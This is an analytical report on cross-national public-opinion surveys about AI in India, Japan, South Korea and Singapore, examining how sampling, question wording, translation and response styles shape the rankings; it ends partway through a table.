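The regional averages are weighted by population, so the Eastern Asian figures mostly describe China. In 2019, 59% of people in China expected AI to mostly help and 9% expected it to mostly harm. Since 9% is below the regional average, the share expecting harm in the rest of the region, which includes Japan and South Korea, must have been above it.

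The 2019 regional figures come from Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, a University of Oxford analysis. They described an "East-West" divide, and the Oxford Internet Institute told journalists in *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020) that people in the West were generally more worried than people in the East. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard also concluded that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to see AI and robotics as beneficial, but their own table contradicts this for South Asia, where 33% expected harm and 31% expected help.

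Comparing the 2019 and 2021 results is risky because the question changed. In Northern America, the shares expecting help and harm both fell, while the share taking no side nearly tripled. The invitation to say "no opinion" came before the whole list of technologies in 2019 but immediately after the AI question in 2021, which may explain this shift. The three-point rise in the share expecting harm in Southern Asia is therefore not good evidence that people there became more worried.

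### South Korea and Japan at the top

For 2021, Lloyd's Register Foundation ranked countries by net score, the share answering "mostly help" minus the share answering "mostly harm". South Korea came first with 55 points (70% help, 15% harm) and Japan second with 49 (62% and 13%). Another 14% in South Korea and 20% in Japan had no opinion or didn't know.

South Korea's lead over Japan is less secure than the ranking suggests. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, the margin of error on the difference between the two net scores is slightly more than 6 points, about as large as the difference itself. Japan was also only one point ahead of Finland. Among people who chose a side, nearly the same proportion expected AI to mostly help in Japan (83%) and South Korea (82%).

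Seven of the ten countries with the highest net scores were European: Finland, Sweden, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. The other three were South Korea, Japan and China. The 2021 results therefore fit a divide between some rich northern countries, plus China, and much of the rest of the world better than one between Asia and the West.

### What the regional figures imply for India and Singapore

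Lloyd's Register Foundation's main reports for the two years give no percentages for India or Singapore. Those figures are only in the foundation's data files and online charts. The 2019 report plots both countries on a graph of AI scepticism against trust in scientists, but without numbers. The regional averages still limit the range in which India's results could fall.

Southern Asia in the 2021 poll meant Afghanistan, Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and on average 31% of people in the region answered "mostly help". India has about three-quarters of the six countries' combined population, so at most 41% of Indians could have given that answer (31 divided by 0.75), give or take a point for rounding. That maximum assumes that nobody in the other five countries did. If, more realistically, between 20% and 45% of people in those countries expected help, the Indian share was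 between 26% and 35%. The regional average was also 31% in 2019, so much the same limits apply to that year.

These figures can't show whether more Indians expected AI to mostly help or mostly harm. Across the region, people expecting harm outnumbered those expecting help by only about 5 points, and Lloyd's Register Foundation describes the region in one place as more likely to expect harm and in another as about evenly split. But the figures rule out Indians being anywhere near as optimistic as people in South Korea or Japan.

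Missing opinions don't change this comparison much. About a third of people in Southern Asia took no side in 2021. Even if all of them had answered "mostly help", the region's share would have been 64%, still below South Korea's 70% and barely above Japan's 62%.

A regional average is uninformative about Singapore, which has less than 1% of Southeastern Asia's population. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Cambridge policy brief based on the 2021 data, lists Singapore, Vietnam and Thailand as the more confident countries in the region, and Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia as the more worried. However, Singapore was outside the top ten countries, so its net score was at most 34 points, the score of tenth-placed Iceland. Singaporeans were therefore on the hopeful side in 2021, but clearly less so than South Koreans or the Japanese.

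### The reversal against Ipsos

Ipsos ran an early version of its AI survey in late 2021, interviewing 19,504 adults online in 28 countries, not including Singapore. The results, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), can be compared with the World Risk Poll results from the same year. For the World Risk Poll, the table uses Southern Asia in place of India.

| Survey and answer, 2021 | India or Southern Asia | South Korea | Japan |
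|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll: AI will mostly help | 31 | 70 | 62 |
| World Risk Poll: AI will mostly harm | 36 | 15 | 13 |
| Ipsos: AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 71 | 62 | 42 |
| Ipsos: AI products make me nervous | 53 | 32 | 20 |

The Ipsos survey and the World Risk Poll rank India and Japan in opposite orders on AI's benefits. In the Ipsos survey, India ranked third of 28 countries and Japan ranked nineteenth. In the World Risk Poll, Japan ranked second of 121, while at most about 41% of Indians expected AI to mostly help. Both surveys can be accurate, since they covered different things and Ipsos interviewed only people who take web surveys.

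Indians were the most nervous of the 28 publics in the Ipsos survey and the Japanese the least, which matches the order of the answers about harm in the World Risk Poll. India's place near the top of so many rankings therefore depends on asking about benefits. Indians who were nervous but saw more benefits than drawbacks could have answered either "help" or "harm".

Japan's pattern also appears outside Asia. In Germany, 59% expected AI to mostly help, but only 37% told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In Sweden, the figures were 58% and 40%.

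### Do the poll's correlates explain India and East Asia?

Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 44% of people with internet access worldwide expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of people without it. In Southern Asia, only 31% of people had used the internet in the past 30 days. If internet users and non-users there had answered as those groups did worldwide, 33% of people in the region would have expected AI to mostly help (0.31 × 44 plus 0.69 × 28). The actual figure was 31%, so low internet use is enough to account for the region's low expectation of benefit.

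The same calculation fails for Eastern Asia. There, 73% of people were online, so the calculation predicts that 40% would expect AI to mostly help, but 57% did. It also fails for Northern America, where 93% were online and only 33% expected AI to mostly help. The good fit for Southern Asia is also partly circular, because the region's people make up a large share of the world's people without internet access.

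Religion gives a similar result. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of those who said it was not. If everyone in Southern Asia were religious, the predicted figure for the region would be 32%, again very close to the actual 31%. The regional average therefore can't show whether religion, lack of internet access or something else explains the low optimism.

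In Eastern Asia, only 17% said religion was important in their daily lives. If religious and non-religious people there had answered as they did worldwide, 45% would have expected AI to mostly help. That is closer to the actual 57% than the prediction based on internet use, but still well below it. The link with religion persisted among people with both internet access and higher education, of whom 47% of the religious and 64% of the non-religious expected AI to mostly help. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that the idea of AI makes many people uneasy on theological grounds, but interviewers didn't ask anyone for their reasons. Non-religious people may also be more hopeful on average because so many of them live in Eastern Asia.

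Worldwide, experience of discrimination was only weakly related to whether people expected AI to help or harm. Among people who had faced discrimination because of their race, skin colour or sex, 35% expected AI to mostly help and 35% expected it to mostly harm, compared with 33% and 32% of everyone else. They differed mainly in being more likely to have an opinion. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India were not among the 16 countries where people who had faced discrimination were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect harm. The worldwide figures exclude China, where Gallup could not ask about discrimination.

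National income is also a doubtful explanation. In 2021, about a third of people in low-income countries (35%) and lower-middle-income countries such as India (34%) expected AI to mostly harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. But in 2019, people in low-income countries were about as likely as people in high-income countries to expect AI to mostly help (45% and 44%).

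Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* suggests another explanation, that people in countries leading AI development are more confident about AI because they are familiar with it. This fits South Korea, Japan and China, but not the United States, where 32% expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm. It also doesn't fit Iceland and Estonia, which were in the top ten without being leading developers.

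In the 2019 data, Neudert and colleagues found that farmers and other agricultural workers were less likely than any other occupational group to expect harm from AI. Worldwide, 28% of them expected harm, 38% expected help and 34% took neither side. Occupation therefore probably doesn't explain the share of Indians who expect harm. Far more people work on the land in India than in Japan or South Korea, but this would tend to add to India's undecided more than to its pessimists.

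### A series that seems to end before ChatGPT

Gallup ran the World Risk Poll again in 2023 and 2025, but the AI question seems to have appeared only in 2019 and 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists AI among the subjects of earlier waves but not among the research priorities for 2025, which were mostly about climate change and natural disasters. The statistics website Our World in Data (2023) has results only for 2019 and 2021, and Roupakia and colleagues were still relying on the 2021 answers in October 2025.

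Gallup conducted the poll before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many respondents would have known AI mainly from voice assistants, films or news about robots. The poll shows how opinion in South Korea, Japan and Southern Asia differed before AI became part of everyday life, but not whether it still differs in the same way.

### What "mostly harm" can reveal about extinction

Several organisations have interpreted what people meant by "mostly harm". Neudert and colleagues treated the answers as opinions about automated decisions in government and public life. Lloyd's Register Foundation linked them to biased algorithms. Visual Capitalist's *World Risk Poll*, an article the foundation sponsored, suggested that Americans might be thinking of lost jobs. The answers don't show how many people had any of these harms, or extinction, in mind.

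Anyone who thought in 2021 that AI would probably kill everyone within 20 years should have answered "mostly harm". If we leave aside people who took no side, at most roughly 15% of South Koreans and 13% of Japanese people held this belief, and the true shares were probably much smaller.

The ceiling doesn't apply to people who saw a real but smaller chance of extinction. Someone who expected AI to bring better medicine and faster growth, with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, could reasonably answer "mostly help". So could someone who expected the danger to arrive only after 2041. The finding that 70% of South Koreans gave that answer is therefore compatible with the Google study's finding, four years later, that 58% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity by 2050.

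Answers to the driverless car question show that people could be hopeful about AI for their country and wary of it for themselves. Worldwide, 27% said they would feel safe in a driverless car and 65% said they would not. None of the four countries was among the ten where people felt safest. The lowest figure in the top ten was 38%, so no more than 38% of people in any of the four countries said they would feel safe. Therefore, at least 32% of South Koreans and 24% of Japanese people expected AI to mostly help people in their country but did not say they would feel safe in a driverless car.

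## Who is interviewed and who is missed

Indians appear much keener on AI in Ipsos's surveys than in Gallup's, probably in part because the two companies interview different groups of people. Gallup's interviewers visit homes in villages and cities across most of the country. In 2026, Ipsos interviewed only Indians who took web surveys and belonged to the most affluent consumer class. The survey method should matter less in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, where nearly everyone has a telephone and internet access.

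### Ipsos's new Indian sample

Until early 2026, Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 people in India for its international surveys, roughly 1,800 of them face to face and 400 online. They came from classes A, B and C, the top three of five, and lived in places ranging from small towns to the largest cities (Ipsos, 2025). The surveys excluded villages, where about two-thirds of Indians live. Ipsos had used the same design for the AI Monitor a year earlier (Ipsos, *Indians perceive artificial intelligence more a boon than bane*, 2024).

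Ipsos switched to its online sample of 1,000 class A respondents in India shortly before the 2026 AI Monitor. *What Worries the World* (2026), Ipsos' monthly survey of public concerns, still used the old design between 20 February and 6 March, two weeks before fieldwork for the AI Monitor began. The change seems to have lasted, as Ipsos again interviewed 1,000 Indians in a survey from late April to early May. MediaNews4U (2026) describes these respondents as the "more connected" part of the urban population.

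In 2024 and 2025, most Indian respondents spoke to an interviewer while people in other countries filled in a web form, so some differences between India and the rest could have come from the way Ipsos asked. The new design removed this problem in 2026 by having everyone use a web form, but to do that Ipsos dropped classes B and C.

Ipsos India reported the 2026 results under the headline *On World Environment Day, 71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026). Further down, the company's chief executive, Suresh Ramalingam, said that the views came from people who were more urban and of a higher socio-economic class than the country as a whole.

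### From 65% to 79% excited

The 2026 AI Monitor gives no earlier figures for India. Ipsos compares results with the previous year for only 28 of the 29 countries that took part in both years, so it probably left India out on purpose. Comparing the 2026 results with Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025) would nevertheless show excitement about AI products rising from 65% to 79%. The table gives the percentages for questions Ipsos asked in all three years.

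| Indian respondents who... | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| say AI products make them excited | 63 | 65 | 79 |
| say AI products make them nervous | 51 | 66 | 63 |
| trust AI not to discriminate | 63 | 67 | 80 |
| expect AI to improve the economy | 52 | 49 | 65 |
| expect AI to improve their health | 51 | 50 | 64 |
| expect AI to improve the time it takes to get things done | 52 | 51 | 73 |
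| expect AI to improve their entertainment | 52 | 50 | 73 |

The 14-point rise in excitement is too large to be due to chance. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points.

The change of sample could explain the entire rise from 65% to 79%. Suppose a third of the 2025 respondents belonged to class A and 79% of them were already excited. For the overall figure to be 65%, 58% of classes B and C would have to be excited (one-third of 79 plus two-thirds of 58 is 65). Dropping those two classes would then raise the result to 79% even if nobody changed their mind. If class A made up half of the 2025 sample, 51% of classes B and C would have to be excited.

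The other rows of the table also suggest that the rise came from the change in sample. Between 2024 and 2025, when the design stayed the same, none of the six hopeful answers moved by more than 4 points. Between 2025 and 2026, all six rose by 13 to 23 points. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products was also higher when interviews were online. It was 71% in Ipsos's online survey of late 2021, 62% in 2024, when most Indian interviews were face to face, and 80% in 2026, when they were all online.

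Some of the rise may still be real, because Indian answers can change a lot even when the method stays the same. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) shows that nervousness about AI rose by 15 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase of any country in the report. Ipsos' *Optimism Soars in India, Up 7% in January 2026* (2026), which also used the old sample, reported a 7-point rise in one month in the share of Indians who thought their country was heading in the right direction.

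Ipsos could largely explain the rise in excitement by publishing the 2025 answers of its class A respondents separately. If about 79% of them were excited that year, the rise came from the change in who was sampled. If about 65% were, affluent Indians became more excited or answered differently online.

Some of India's unusual results in Ipsos's surveys predate the new sample. Bricker (2023), in *World Affairs*, showed that in autumn 2023, when Ipsos still used the old sample, Indians were the least worried of 30 publics about AI-enabled weapons, hacking, deepfakes and surveillance. Ipsos included classes B and C that year, so low worry was not confined to the very affluent, though it may have been confined to towns and cities.

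### How little class A reveals about the whole country

Kantar's *Why understanding India's growing middle class is harder than ever before* explains that a household's class in the New Consumer Classification System (NCCS) depends on the chief earner's education and on possessions as basic as electricity and ceiling fans. The system has twelve groups. Research Live (2011) reported that when the system was introduced, the top group, A1, contained 0.5% of households, more than half of them in the six largest cities. Class A combines A1 with the two groups below it.

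The share of Indians in class A has to be estimated from television data. In 2016, 21% of households with a television were in class A, according to the trade publication afaqs!, and close to two-thirds of all households had a television, according to Business Standard. Multiplying the two gives 14% of all households, assuming nearly all class A households had a television. The share of adults was probably similar. It may have grown since, because Indian households have bought more appliances, and BARC India's *TV Universe Estimates 2020* (2020) noted that the mix of classes was changing.

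We can use this share to work out how much a survey of class A reveals about India as a whole. Say the survey covers a share *s* of adults, and a share *a* of those adults agree with a statement. The national figure is then at least *s* × *a*, if nobody outside the covered group agrees, and at most *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*), if everybody outside it does.

For excitement about AI in India, *s* is 0.14 and *a* is 0.79, so the limits are 11% (0.14 × 0.79) and 97% (11% plus the 86% of adults outside class A). On its own, the finding that 79% of affluent Indians are excited is therefore compatible with almost any national figure. If class A has grown to a quarter of adults, the limits are 20% and 95%. These calculations assume that the 79% holds for all of class A, although Ipsos interviewed only class A people who take web surveys.

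Narrowing the limits requires an assumption about everyone else. If between 30% and 70% of other Indians were excited, the national figure would be between 37% and 71%, but almost all of that range comes from the assumption.

The same method applies to the Google study, in which 71% of Indian respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity by 2050. If the online sample correctly represented half of Indian adults, the national figure would be between 36% and 86%, and even the lower limit would exceed the 27% found in Germany. If the sample represented only 30% of adults, the lower limit would fall to 21%, so India's figure might not be higher than Germany's.

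### Door-to-door interviews in India

Pew and Gallup avoid most of this problem by going to people's homes. In spring 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,566 people in India. Gallup and Langer Research Associates directed the interviewing, according to Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026). A weakness in Gallup's Indian fieldwork could therefore affect both Pew's results and Gallup's, so Pew's are not a fully independent check on Gallup's.

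Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes Gallup's methods in 2025, several years after it last asked the poll's question about AI. Gallup divides a country by region or settlement size and, where it has good population figures, picks local areas at random, giving larger areas a greater chance. Interviewers complete eight or ten interviews in each area. In India, they interviewed 3,058 people in 11 languages. Gallup left out the north-eastern states, remote islands, and Jammu and Kashmir, which together have less than 10% of the population. By the formula above, these exclusions leave less than 10 points of uncertainty about a national figure, compared with 86 for Ipsos's class A sample.

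In door-to-door surveys, the interviewer tries a household up to three times before replacing it with another. The interviewer also replaces the household if the person the computer selected is away for the rest of the fieldwork. People who work long hours or travel for work are therefore easier to miss than people who stay at home.

Interviewing neighbours also makes a sample less precise, because people who live close together tend to think alike. Gallup expresses the loss as a design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies the variance of a result:

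design effect = 1 + (*c* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *c* is the number of interviews in each area and *ρ* measures how similar the answers within an area are. In Gallup's example, *c* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, so the design effect is 1.9. Gallup's published margin of error for India, 2.2 points, allows for weighting but not for clustering. Multiplying it by the square root of 1.9 gives 3.0 points. After adjusting for both weighting and clustering, the 3,058 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,060.

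Pew Research Center (2025) also warns that practical difficulties in the field can bias results. In India, for example, Pew Research Center (2026) does not treat some of its 2023 results as comparable with later ones, because the share of people who said "don't know" or gave no answer was so different. Interviewers may have varied in how hard they pressed for an opinion. This matters for polling on AI, since 26% of Indian respondents gave Pew no answer in 2025 when asked how they felt about it. In the Google study, only 4% of Indian respondents chose "don't know" when asked about the destruction of humanity. These online respondents were more familiar with AI, but they may also have found it easier to click on an answer than to defend one to an interviewer at the door.

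### Telephones and web panels in the three richer countries

In Japan, South Korea and Singapore, Gallup telephones people instead. The table compares its 2025 fieldwork there and in India. The response rates are medians for each country's region, and the median for Southeastern Asia is a poor guide to Singapore's own rate because Gallup visited homes in most of that region.

| Gallup fieldwork, 2025 | India | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
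|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Face to face | Landline and mobile | Landline and mobile | Mobile |
| Interviews | 3,058 | 1,006 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| Design effect of weighting | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Margin of error (points) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Response rate in the region | 65% | 4% | 4% | 34% |

The high design effects in South Korea and Singapore come from large weights, which pollsters usually need when some groups are hard to reach. South Korea's sample of 1,002 was about as precise as a simple random sample of 500. In Singapore, Gallup interviewed in English, Chinese and Malay but not in Tamil, the fourth official language.

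If everyone who didn't respond to a telephone poll with a 4% response rate counted as missing, *s* would be 0.04 and the limits on a national figure would be 96 points apart, wider than for Ipsos in India. A telephone poll is informative only if the people who don't respond think much like those who do. This is a reasonable assumption for questions about AI, since most people ignore unknown numbers for reasons unrelated to technology. Assuming that Indian villagers think like affluent people online would be much less reasonable.

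Ipsos considers its online samples in Japan and South Korea representative of adults under 75, but describes its Singapore sample as more urban, educated or affluent than the population and as reflecting the more "connected" part of it. Because Singapore is a city-state, the likely bias is towards educated and well-off people. Japan and South Korea should have less of this bias because almost everyone Ipsos wants to interview there is online. Panels in those countries can include people from every class and region, and they don't miss any group as large as India's villagers. The remaining bias comes from who chooses to join a panel, since people who enjoy answering questions on a screen may also like new technology more than most.

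Ipsos's age limits leave a more definite gap. It interviews people aged 16 to 74 in Japan and South Korea and 21 to 74 in Singapore, but sets no upper limit in India. Nearly a fifth of Japanese people aged 16 and over are 75 or older. Ipsos found that AI products made 31% of Japanese respondents nervous. Including people aged 75 and over would put the figure between 25%, if none of them were nervous, and 44%, if all of them were. Poushter and colleagues found more concern among older Japanese people, which suggests that the figure for everyone aged 16 and over is above 31%. If half of those aged 75 and over were nervous, it would be 35%, still well below Ipsos's figures for Singapore and India.

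### What weights and controls can correct

Pollsters can reply that they weight their samples to match the population and that differences between countries remain after further adjustment. The best evidence for this comes from the Melbourne team's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It reported that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more positive about AI and more likely to think that its benefits outweighed its risks. This pattern was especially strong in six countries, including India. These differences between emerging and advanced economies held after the team controlled for age and education.

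Controlling for age and education is like comparing a 30-year-old Indian graduate with a 30-year-old Japanese graduate. Indians still seemed keener on AI after this adjustment, so a higher share of young graduates in the Indian sample can't fully explain the difference.

But the controls cannot show what people outside the panels think. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) states that the Melbourne study relied on online panels in every country. Suppose 60% of the Indian non-graduates on a panel are excited about AI, compared with 30% of Indian non-graduates who never go online. If nine in ten non-graduates are offline, the true figure for all non-graduates is 33%. Weighting the panel's non-graduates up to their share of the population would still give 60% for the group. Controlling for education wouldn't help either, because the data include no one who is offline.

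Garimella (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Tracker*, tried to correct an Indian online sample by adding about 600 face-to-face interviews in rural areas and weighting the combined sample of 1,795 by age, gender and whether people lived in a town or a village. Garimella still describes the estimates of AI use as upper limits, because people who answer surveys online are more likely to use AI and there is no straightforward way to adjust for this.

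The Melbourne results also suggest that Indian web panels overstate trust in AI and acceptance of it. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people, higher earners and graduates were more likely to trust and accept AI, and these panels contain too many of all three. Controlling for age and education corrects only part of this. The team does not mention controlling for income, so wealthier Indian respondents could account for some of the difference that remained.

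## Question wording, translation and habits of answering

Ipsos, Pew and Gallup would still have ranked Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India differently if they had interviewed the same people. They ask about different things and offer different answer options, and some key words have no close equivalent in Japanese, Korean or Hindi. People also differ in how readily they agree with a statement, whatever it says.

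### Products, daily life and thinking robots

Ipsos asks about "products and services using AI", Pew about AI in daily life, and Gallup asked about machines or robots that think and make decisions. People who don't know which products use AI may find a question about them hard to answer. In Ipsos's *A.I.に対する世界の見方 2023* (2023), the Japanese edition of that year's survey, 68% of South Koreans but only 38% of Japanese said they knew which products use AI. The Japanese were also the least likely of 31 publics to say they understood what AI is (43%). Someone who can't name an AI product has little reason to agree that such products are exciting, but can easily imagine a thinking robot. This may partly explain why Japan ranked so much higher in the 2021 World Risk Poll than in Ipsos's survey that year.

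The description of AI may matter less than this suggests. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported a survey by Google and Ipsos of 10,005 people in eight countries, including South Korea and India. In a trial run with 1,300 Americans, people who saw a definition of AI gave similar later answers to those who didn't. But adding a definition is a smaller change than switching from products to robots.

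### Me, my country and humanity

A country's rank also depends on who or what AI is supposed to help. In 2023 Ipsos asked whether AI would make several things better over the next three to five years. The table gives the percentage who said it would, with each country's rank among the 31 countries in brackets.

| AI will improve... | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
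| the time I need to get things done | 57 (14th) | 64 (8th) | 61 (12th) | 33 (31st) |
| my health | 50 (6th) | 40 (14th) | 38 (15th) | 16 (31st) |
| my job | 48 (7th) | 41 (10th) | 23 (28th) | 19 (31st) |
| my country's economy | 54 (3rd) | 50 (5th) | 34 (12th) | 22 (28th) |
| the job market | 49 (6th) | 37 (12th) | 17 (31st) | 22 (20th) |

Japan came last on all three questions about the respondent's own life, but it ranked 17th on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In the press release *「AI にワクワクする」を感じている日本人 51％* (2023), Ipsos' Japanese office suggested that people couldn't yet picture how AI would affect their own work and health. South Korea ranked 12th on the economy and last on the job market, so its rank depended less on whether Ipsos asked about the respondent or the country than on which national outcome it asked about.

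Personal and general worries about AI can differ widely. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 64% of British adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about their own current job.

People can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In the Google study, at least 53% of Indian respondents both expected people like them to benefit from AI and thought it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

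### Which answers people can give

In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues asked people who had heard of AI whether it would be good or bad for society in the long term. Only 23% of South Koreans said "mostly good", and 60% chose "either good or bad for society, depending on what happens". When Pew asked South Koreans a few months later whether AI had been good or bad for society, 69% said good. Kelley and colleagues asked about the future in an online survey, while Pew asked about the present by telephone, but the option "depending on what happens" probably accounts for much of the difference. Only 26% chose that option in India, where 51% said "mostly good".

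Letting people say they have no opinion can also change a ranking. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, Northern America led Southeastern Asia by 4 points in the share of people expecting AI to mostly help. That lead had disappeared in the 2021 poll, after Gallup moved the invitation to say "no opinion". Yet among Northern Americans who took a side, the share expecting help hardly changed (47% in 2019, 49% in 2021).

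Answers can depend on whether a question asks if job loss is possible or how likely it is. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that two-thirds of internet users in both South Korea and India agreed that AI *might* replace their jobs. When Ipsos asked how *likely* this was within five years, 58% in India but only 40% in South Korea called it likely. Many South Koreans apparently consider it possible but don't expect it soon.

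### "Excited", "nervous" and "concerned" in translation

Ipsos' 2023 Japanese report translated "makes me nervous" as *iraira*, which means irritated. Only 23% of Japanese respondents agreed, the lowest share of the 31 countries. The summary by Ipsos (2024) used *fuan*, the ordinary word for anxiety. Both translated "excited" as *wakuwaku*, the fluttering feeling of looking forward to something, but the summary by Ipsos (2025) switched to *kitai*, which means hope or expectation and doesn't necessarily involve excitement.

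These words come from Ipsos's reports, and the questionnaires may have used others. If Japanese respondents did see *iraira* in 2023 and *fuan* in 2026, the change of word could explain why the share who were nervous rose from 23% to 31%. It is unlikely to explain why Japan's share is so low. Even at 31%, Japanese respondents were only half as likely as Indian respondents to be nervous.

The English word "nervous" may have caused a larger distortion. In 2023 the six most nervous publics were those of Australia, the UK, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Ireland, all mainly English-speaking. "Nervous" is a mild word in English, and the usual translations may be stronger. Pew's question about concern gives this idea some support. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported that roughly half of Italians and Brazilians were more concerned than excited,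 about the same as in the United States and Australia. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, however, Italians (50%) and Brazilians (51%) were much less likely than Americans (63%) to be nervous. The surveys were two years apart, and the word can't fully explain the differences, because only 53% of people in Singapore were nervous, even though English is the main language of schools and offices there.

Korean has several possible translations of "excited". *Heungbun* suggests agitation, *seollem* is close to the Japanese *wakuwaku*, and *gidae* is hopeful expectation. *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (이, 2025), a report for the polling company Hankook Research, uses *gidae* in its finding that hope and concern (*uryeo*) coexist. If the AI Monitor used a word like *gidae* and the Google study's list of emotions used a word like *heungbun*, that would help explain why far more South Koreans were "excited" in the Monitor.

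The natural Hindi word for "excited" is *utsahit*, which is closer to "enthusiastic", and *chintit* means both "concerned" and "worried". In English, "concerned" can mean only that someone thinks AI calls for some care, and a Hindi speaker who holds that view may find *chintit* too strong. Face-to-face surveys of India also use other languages, and each translation has its own shades of meaning.

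Kelley and colleagues took unusual care with translation. They hired a specialist survey translation firm, rewrote English phrases that would translate badly, and gave the translators guidelines for each question and fixed versions of the answer scales. These steps make the wording more consistent, but they can't ensure that a Korean word has exactly the same range of meaning as "excited".

### Agreeing with everything and avoiding extremes

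Survey researchers distinguish three common response styles. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle of a scale, and extreme responding is a preference for its ends.

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) gave secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States 57 questions with seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the American students chose the ends most often. The differences were too small to change how the countries compared on average scores, but they matter more for opinion polls, which usually report the share of people above some point on the scale. In a study of 26 countries, Harzing (2006) found that people who answered in English chose more middle answers, while people who answered in their native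 language chose more extreme ones. The choice of language could therefore affect results in Singapore and India, where many people answer in English as a second language.

Answers to the Google study's question about the destruction of humanity fit the older findings. In Japan, 10% of people chose either end of the scale, as did 12% in South Korea, compared with 18% in Singapore, 24% in the United States and 29% in India. Middle answers are also popular outside Asia. In 15 of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, more people chose "equally concerned and excited" than any other answer.

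Acquiescence is harder to detect, but it should produce high average agreement that varies little between statements, because people who agree with everything don't distinguish between them. In 2023, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with ten statements, on subjects from understanding AI to trusting companies with personal data. The table summarises the percentages who agreed.

| Ten statements, 2023 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | 31-country average |
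|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 64 | 62 | 64 | 43 | 55 |
| Lowest | 58 | 53 | 40 | 23 | 49 |
| Highest | 67 | 78 | 82 | 65 | 67 |

Indians and South Koreans agreed equally often on average, but South Korean agreement ranged over 42 points and Indian agreement over only 9. India's range was by far the narrowest of the 31 countries, followed by Italy's at 19. Indian answers varied just as little in 2025. According to Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*, 65% were excited, 66% were nervous, 65% trusted the government to regulate AI and 67% wanted companies to disclose their use of it.

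This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Indians agree with statements out of habit. Opinions on different subjects can be equally common by chance. Most Indian respondents in those years also spoke to an interviewer, and it is harder to contradict a statement in conversation than on a web form. When Ipsos moved entirely online in 2026, the shares who were excited (79%) and nervous (63%) were no longer equal.

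Japan has the opposite pattern. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) noted that Japan was consistently among the countries least likely to agree with eight Ipsos statements in 2025. Yet in 2023, 65% of Japanese respondents agreed that AI would greatly change their daily lives within three to five years, the same share as in India. Either the Japanese expected considerably more change than Indians did and their reluctance to agree hid the difference, or that reluctance varies between statements.

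Kelley and colleagues reported that Indian panels are also well known in the survey industry for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. They advised readers to bear this in mind when interpreting Indian optimism.

### Trusting machines and trusting people

Two statements in the 2026 AI Monitor show how response styles can affect headline figures. Respondents said whether they trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people, and whether they trusted other people not to. In India, 80% trusted AI and 81% trusted people, compared with 42% and 28% in Japan.

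The 81% who said they trust people to be fair is a surprisingly high figure for India, where discrimination by caste and religion is a constant political issue. The answers may be partly sincere, since Ipsos interviewed affluent people, who are less likely to suffer such discrimination. Respondents may also tend to agree with any statement that begins with "I trust". If so, that tendency also inflates the 80% for AI, which Ipsos' Indian report presents as a sign of trust in AI.

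Comparing the two answers within each country removes much of that problem. Ipsos (2024) made this comparison in an earlier round and concluded that people in 29 of 32 countries thought humans were more likely than AI to discriminate. In 2026, trust in AI's fairness was 38 points higher in India than in Japan. However, Indians trusted AI 1 point less than they trusted people, while the Japanese trusted AI 14 points more than people.

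The Japanese were the least likely of the 32 publics to agree that companies should have to disclose their use of AI (68%). A general reluctance to agree would explain both this result and their answer about AI and discrimination. Taken separately, the first would suggest that they are unusually trusting, and the second that they are unusually suspicious.

### Excitement minus nervousness

The same approach works for feelings. Suppose that *E* per cent of a public are truly excited and *N* per cent truly nervous, and that acquiescence adds *b* points to agreement with any statement. The net score is then

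(*E* + *b*) − (*N* + *b*) = *E* − *N*

and the habit cancels out. The table applies this to the 2026 figures, with three other countries from the same survey by Ipsos.

| 2026 | Excited | Nervous | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | +34 |
| India | 79 | 63 | +16 |
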